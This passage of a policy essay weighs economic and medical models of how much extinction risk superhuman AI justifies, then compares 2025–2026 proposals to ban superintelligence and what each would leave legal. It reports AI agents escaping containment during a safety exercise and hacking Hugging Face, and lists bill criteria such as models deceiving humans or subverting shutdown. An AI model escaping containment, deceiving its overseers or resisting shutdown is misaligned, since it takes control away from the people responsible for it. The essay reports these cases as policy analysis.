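| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the results near γ = 1 unappealing, because when γ is 1 or less, unlimited consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk.

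When γ is 2, well-being equals a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Doubling consumption adds 0.5 to well-being, and going from there to infinite consumption adds only another 0.5. An AI that doubled everyone's consumption would therefore provide half of all the well-being that more consumption could bring. So the claim that most of AI's value requires superhuman general AI is much weaker for well-being from consumption than for output.

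The value of longer lives isn't capped in the same way, which is why halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk so much. For the same reason, medical tools could do more than economic ones to weaken the case for taking a large risk. We can show this with Jones's formula by assuming that the world without superhuman AI also improves. The figures below use γ = 2 and the superhuman AI from the last column of the table above, which brings 10% growth and a death rate of 0.5% a year.

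| Growth and death rate without superhuman AI | Largest extinction risk worth accepting for it |
|---|---|
| 2% growth, 1% death rate (Jones's own case) | 29% |
| 3% growth, 1% death rate | 28% |
| 3% growth, 0.75% death rate | 17% |
| 3% growth, 0.5% death rate | 3% |

Tools that matched superhuman AI only in medicine would still remove most of the reason to accept a large risk. All these figures compare building superhuman AI now with never building it, but Jones acknowledges that delaying until the risk falls may be best.

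### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will otherwise die. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 now. Launching it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years to the current 40, the limit would be 33%.

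Like Jones's figures, these limits compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety improves. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with and without a discount rate, which gives less weight to later years of life.

| Extinction risk at the start | Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3% discount rate |
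|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |

Discounting future years favors a longer wait here because most of the benefit lies centuries ahead, while extinction would take away the nearer years, which count most. It can favor a shorter wait if superintelligence would also make life much better, because waiting delays that improvement.

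The best waits Bostrom calculates are probably too short. To get an average of 40 remaining years from a constant death rate, he has to assume that 2.5% of people die each year. The real figure is about 0.75%, because so many people now alive are young. Putting 0.75% into his formula raises the best wait in the table's second row from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is slightly too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, though only modestly over a decade.

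Better medicine would also make the optimal wait longer. In Bostrom's example, if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would expose people to about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. He thinks specialised AI could produce such a breakthrough, but doubts it would happen quickly, because treatments need trials and then take time to reach the whole world.

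Bostrom suggests moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. This is reasonable, but the system would have to stay under control during that research, and competitors would have to be far enough behind to allow the pause. Bostrom himself says the leader is only a few months ahead. He also says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

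### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's paper considers only people alive today. If extinction would also prevent the lives of ten times as many future people, the 30 million lives lost to a year's delay would be about 0.03% of the total. The reduction in extinction risk needed to justify that delay would fall from 0.4 to 0.03 percentage points, so almost any real improvement in safety would justify waiting.

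Other dangers limit this argument. If nuclear war and engineered pandemics carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and superhuman AI would remove it, waiting a year would have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.13 percentage points to be justified. Binder (2021), who modelled this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk from AI of a few per cent.

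Jones found that giving the future more weight can even raise the acceptable risk. At γ = 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% for an AI that only brings unlimited consumption, but raises it from 30% to 91% for an AI that also halves the death rate, because every later generation lives longer too. The alternative here is again never building the AI. If it were delayed by a few years, nearly all of those generations would still live longer, so counting them is a reason to build superhuman AI eventually but not to build it soon.

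Governments don't need to settle how much future people count before they act. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from that valuation. In most of its scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, or about $340 billion for the United States, is justified even if future generations count for nothing.

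If the money made safety research twice as effective, so that each year removed a fifth of the remaining risk instead of a tenth, the best wait in the earlier example would fall only from nine years to eight. But the risk remaining after the wait would be 1.7% instead of 3.9%.

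## Where would a legal limit fall, and what would it leave in use?

Holding off on superhuman AI would take a law or a treaty, and what that banned would determine how much value people could still get from AI in the meantime. The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 set very different limits. The highest would allow an AI that matched a capable adult at everything, while the lowest would probably ban models that can't yet do that.

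### What each proposal would ban

The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, sets the highest limit. It calls for a ban on AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

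Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

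The version they introduced on 23 September seems to set a higher threshold. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks. An AI that only matched human performance would be illegal under the first wording but not under the second.

This difference may have little effect in practice, because the bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, lists the first two traits below, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the next three.

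- The system can automate or greatly accelerate AI research.
- It can get around restrictions to hack into computers.
- It can help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- It can deceive humans.
- It can modify its own functions.
- It can probably also subvert commands to shut down, an ability that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives as an example of what the bill would ban.

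The bill would also pause development of any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, bases its proposed limit on computing power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. It would also restrict research towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI.

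The British proposal defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The bill would also provide for monitoring and restricting precursors to such AI.

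### Four systems under the four proposals

The table applies each proposal as literally as possible. The passive predictor is an imagined version of Scientist AI that roughly matches the best models of late 2026 in knowledge and reasoning but takes no actions.

| System | Statement | US bill | Draft international agreement | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Legal | Probably legal | Legal | Legal |
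| Driverless car | Legal | Probably legal | Legal to use, with a limit on new training | Legal |
| Passive general predictor | Legal | Probably banned | Legal only if trained below the limit | Probably legal |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably legal | Probably banned | Probably legal to use, but no successor of similar size | Unclear |

AlphaFold would stay legal under nearly any reading of the limits. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 of Google's TPU processor cores, which could have performed at most about 7.5 × 10^21 operations in that time. That is below even the draft agreement's monitoring threshold, and less than a thousandth of the US threshold for a pause.

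The US bill is less clear about other narrow biological tools. RFdiffusion designs new proteins, so a prosecutor could argue that it helps people design biological weapons. The result would depend on how much help is enough to break the law, and a broad reading could take some of the most useful tools in medicine out of use.

A driverless car would be legal under the UK bill, because a single car driving around a roadblock doesn't seriously damage national security. The bill's wording could still seem to cover one, since a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic, which is a fairly literal case of circumventing a human authority.

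Lack of autonomy would do little to exempt the passive predictor from the US bill. The predictor could help a chemist design a weapon, or speed up AI research, by answering questions. A scaffold could also turn it into an agent, and the bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that people can easily modify. Under the Statement, a passive system would also be illegal if it outperformed everyone at nearly everything. The UK bill is less restrictive of passive systems, since a system that only answers questions is less able to subvert the authorities by itself.

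Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 takes more account of autonomy, though it would test advanced systems rather than ban superintelligence. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes the bill's main concern as systems that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape control. A definition that requires all of these traits leaves far more AI in use than one that requires only one.

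Astra is the hardest case for the UK bill. Over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise in 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The incident is good evidence that general agents can get around their operators, but weaker evidence that they could defeat a government.

### Would the US bill outlaw models people already use?

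Reason argues that the bill would cover today's models, based on how its sponsors describe them. When they announced the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits, and either is enough for a model to be covered. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, gives the second claim some support.

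The objection looks correct, and the problem is more serious because it extends beyond the leading companies. The bill covers possession as well as development, so anyone who had downloaded an open model with one of the traits could be breaking the law. Reason adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The sponsors argue publicly that current models are already dangerous. In their announcement, they cite the OpenAI incident and say the company took nearly two weeks to discover it. They also say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, but that none has taken meaningful steps to do so. On this view, a law that covers today's models is working as it should. But according to Roll Call, Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and said he was excited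 about medical breakthroughs.

The proposed department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which could let some models return to use. Removing knowledge of a particular weapon would be easier than removing the ability to hack or do AI research, because those abilities depend on the programming skill that customers pay for.

Casar has since suggested a narrower limit. In November he called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Such a bill could leave chatbots and medical models alone. But someone would still have to define recursive self-improvement, which the current bill mentions once without defining. A strict definition could include Google's use of AlphaEvolve to shorten the training of Gemini models by 1%.

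### What would a ban give up?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, called the US proposal "a profound mistake" on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. ITIF (2026) argues that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families, and that many of the worst risks remain speculative.

Campaigners reply that they want to keep useful AI. In a statement quoted by California Insider, ControlAI says that specialised AI, "such as those advancing science and medicine", helps growth, innovation and public services. Sobel told Parliament that AI could bring vast benefits, but that a superintelligent system would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool.

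This is a good answer for AlphaFold and weather models, but it leaves out general models with uneven abilities, which are neither specialised nor superintelligent. They could eventually add something like 5–10% to US output even without further improvement, and a ban on any system with a precursor trait would put most of that gain at risk. ITIF's objection is therefore strong against the US bill as written, but much weaker against the Statement, which would leave every current model in use. The Statement would give up only the benefits of a kind of AI that nobody has yet built, and those benefits are at least as speculative as the risks.

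The draft agreement falls between the two. People could go on learning to use existing models, and companies could keep building small narrow ones, but they would lose the gains from larger general models. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up beneficial abilities and America's technological lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think this is worthwhile because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

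### Measuring a system before it exists

A limit based on what an AI can do is hard to apply in practice because developers don't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. By then the banned system exists, and somebody could steal it or lose control of it.

This problem is most severe for limits based on outcomes. To enforce the UK bill's main definition, a prosecutor would have to show that a system could seriously damage national security, preferably without a test that risks causing the damage. The company's lawyers would argue that it could not, and both sides might have credible evidence. ControlAI proposes restricting precursors as well, but that requires a list of them, and the US bill shows how easily such a list can grow to include existing products.

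A longer list also produces more false alarms. Suppose a regulator tests for six traits, and each test wrongly fails 5% of harmless models. If the errors are independent, about 26% of harmless models will fail at least one test (1 − 0.95^6). Requiring stronger evidence for each trait would reduce the false alarms but let through more of the dangerous models.

Computing power is easier to measure in advance, because a company has to decide how many chips to use and for how long, but it is only a rough guide to ability. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they acknowledge, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model. A new model of that size would be illegal under their agreement but too small to fall under the US pause. Hawley's bill would not count it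 as advanced either, since its threshold for advanced AI is 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket.

Their agreement would also prohibit anyone from keeping computing power equal to more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. A small group could therefore secretly break the rule on approval but would find it hard to train a leading model.

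Better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit on computing power, which is partly why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research. Restrictions on research would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can find a data centre by its electricity use but would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research. A limit on training would also miss systems that combine many calls to small, legal models.

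A law could reduce these problems by using both kinds of limit. Computing power would determine which projects needed permission before training, and tests during and after training would determine which models companies could release. The US bill would partly do this by requiring companies to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. A clear exemption for models trained only on data for one task, such as protein structures or road scenes, would protect most narrow systems, though dangerous biological tools would still need separate rules.

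### Could the limit survive competition?

Competition between companies is the easier problem. A company that stops alone loses customers to its rivals, but a national law can stop every company at once. Casar says that relying on voluntary commitments, with each company choosing its own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support such a law.

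Competition between countries is a harder problem. ITIF says that China will not stop just because the United States does, so a U.S. ban would give China an advantage without removing the risk. Scher and colleagues largely agree about a ban in one country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

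Both bills therefore direct their governments to seek international agreements, but the US pause would start immediately, without waiting for other countries. A British parliamentarian who defended a superintelligence bill in PoliticsHome conceded that the bill might not "on its own, deliver an international agreement".

Neither bill is likely to become law soon. Private members' bills rarely pass in Britain, and Republicans control the US Congress. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A leader who believes that has a strong reason to cross the limit secretly, while one who expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control has much less to gain from crossing it.

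An agreement would be easiest to enforce while leading models still need thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. They hoped to stop that progress before AI could automate AI research, and there is now less time to do so.

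Governments would also have less economic reason to cheat if the systems still permitted, existing models and narrow tools, brought faster growth and better medicines. The military reason would be harder to remove, because a country with the second-best system for cyberattack and defence may still lose.
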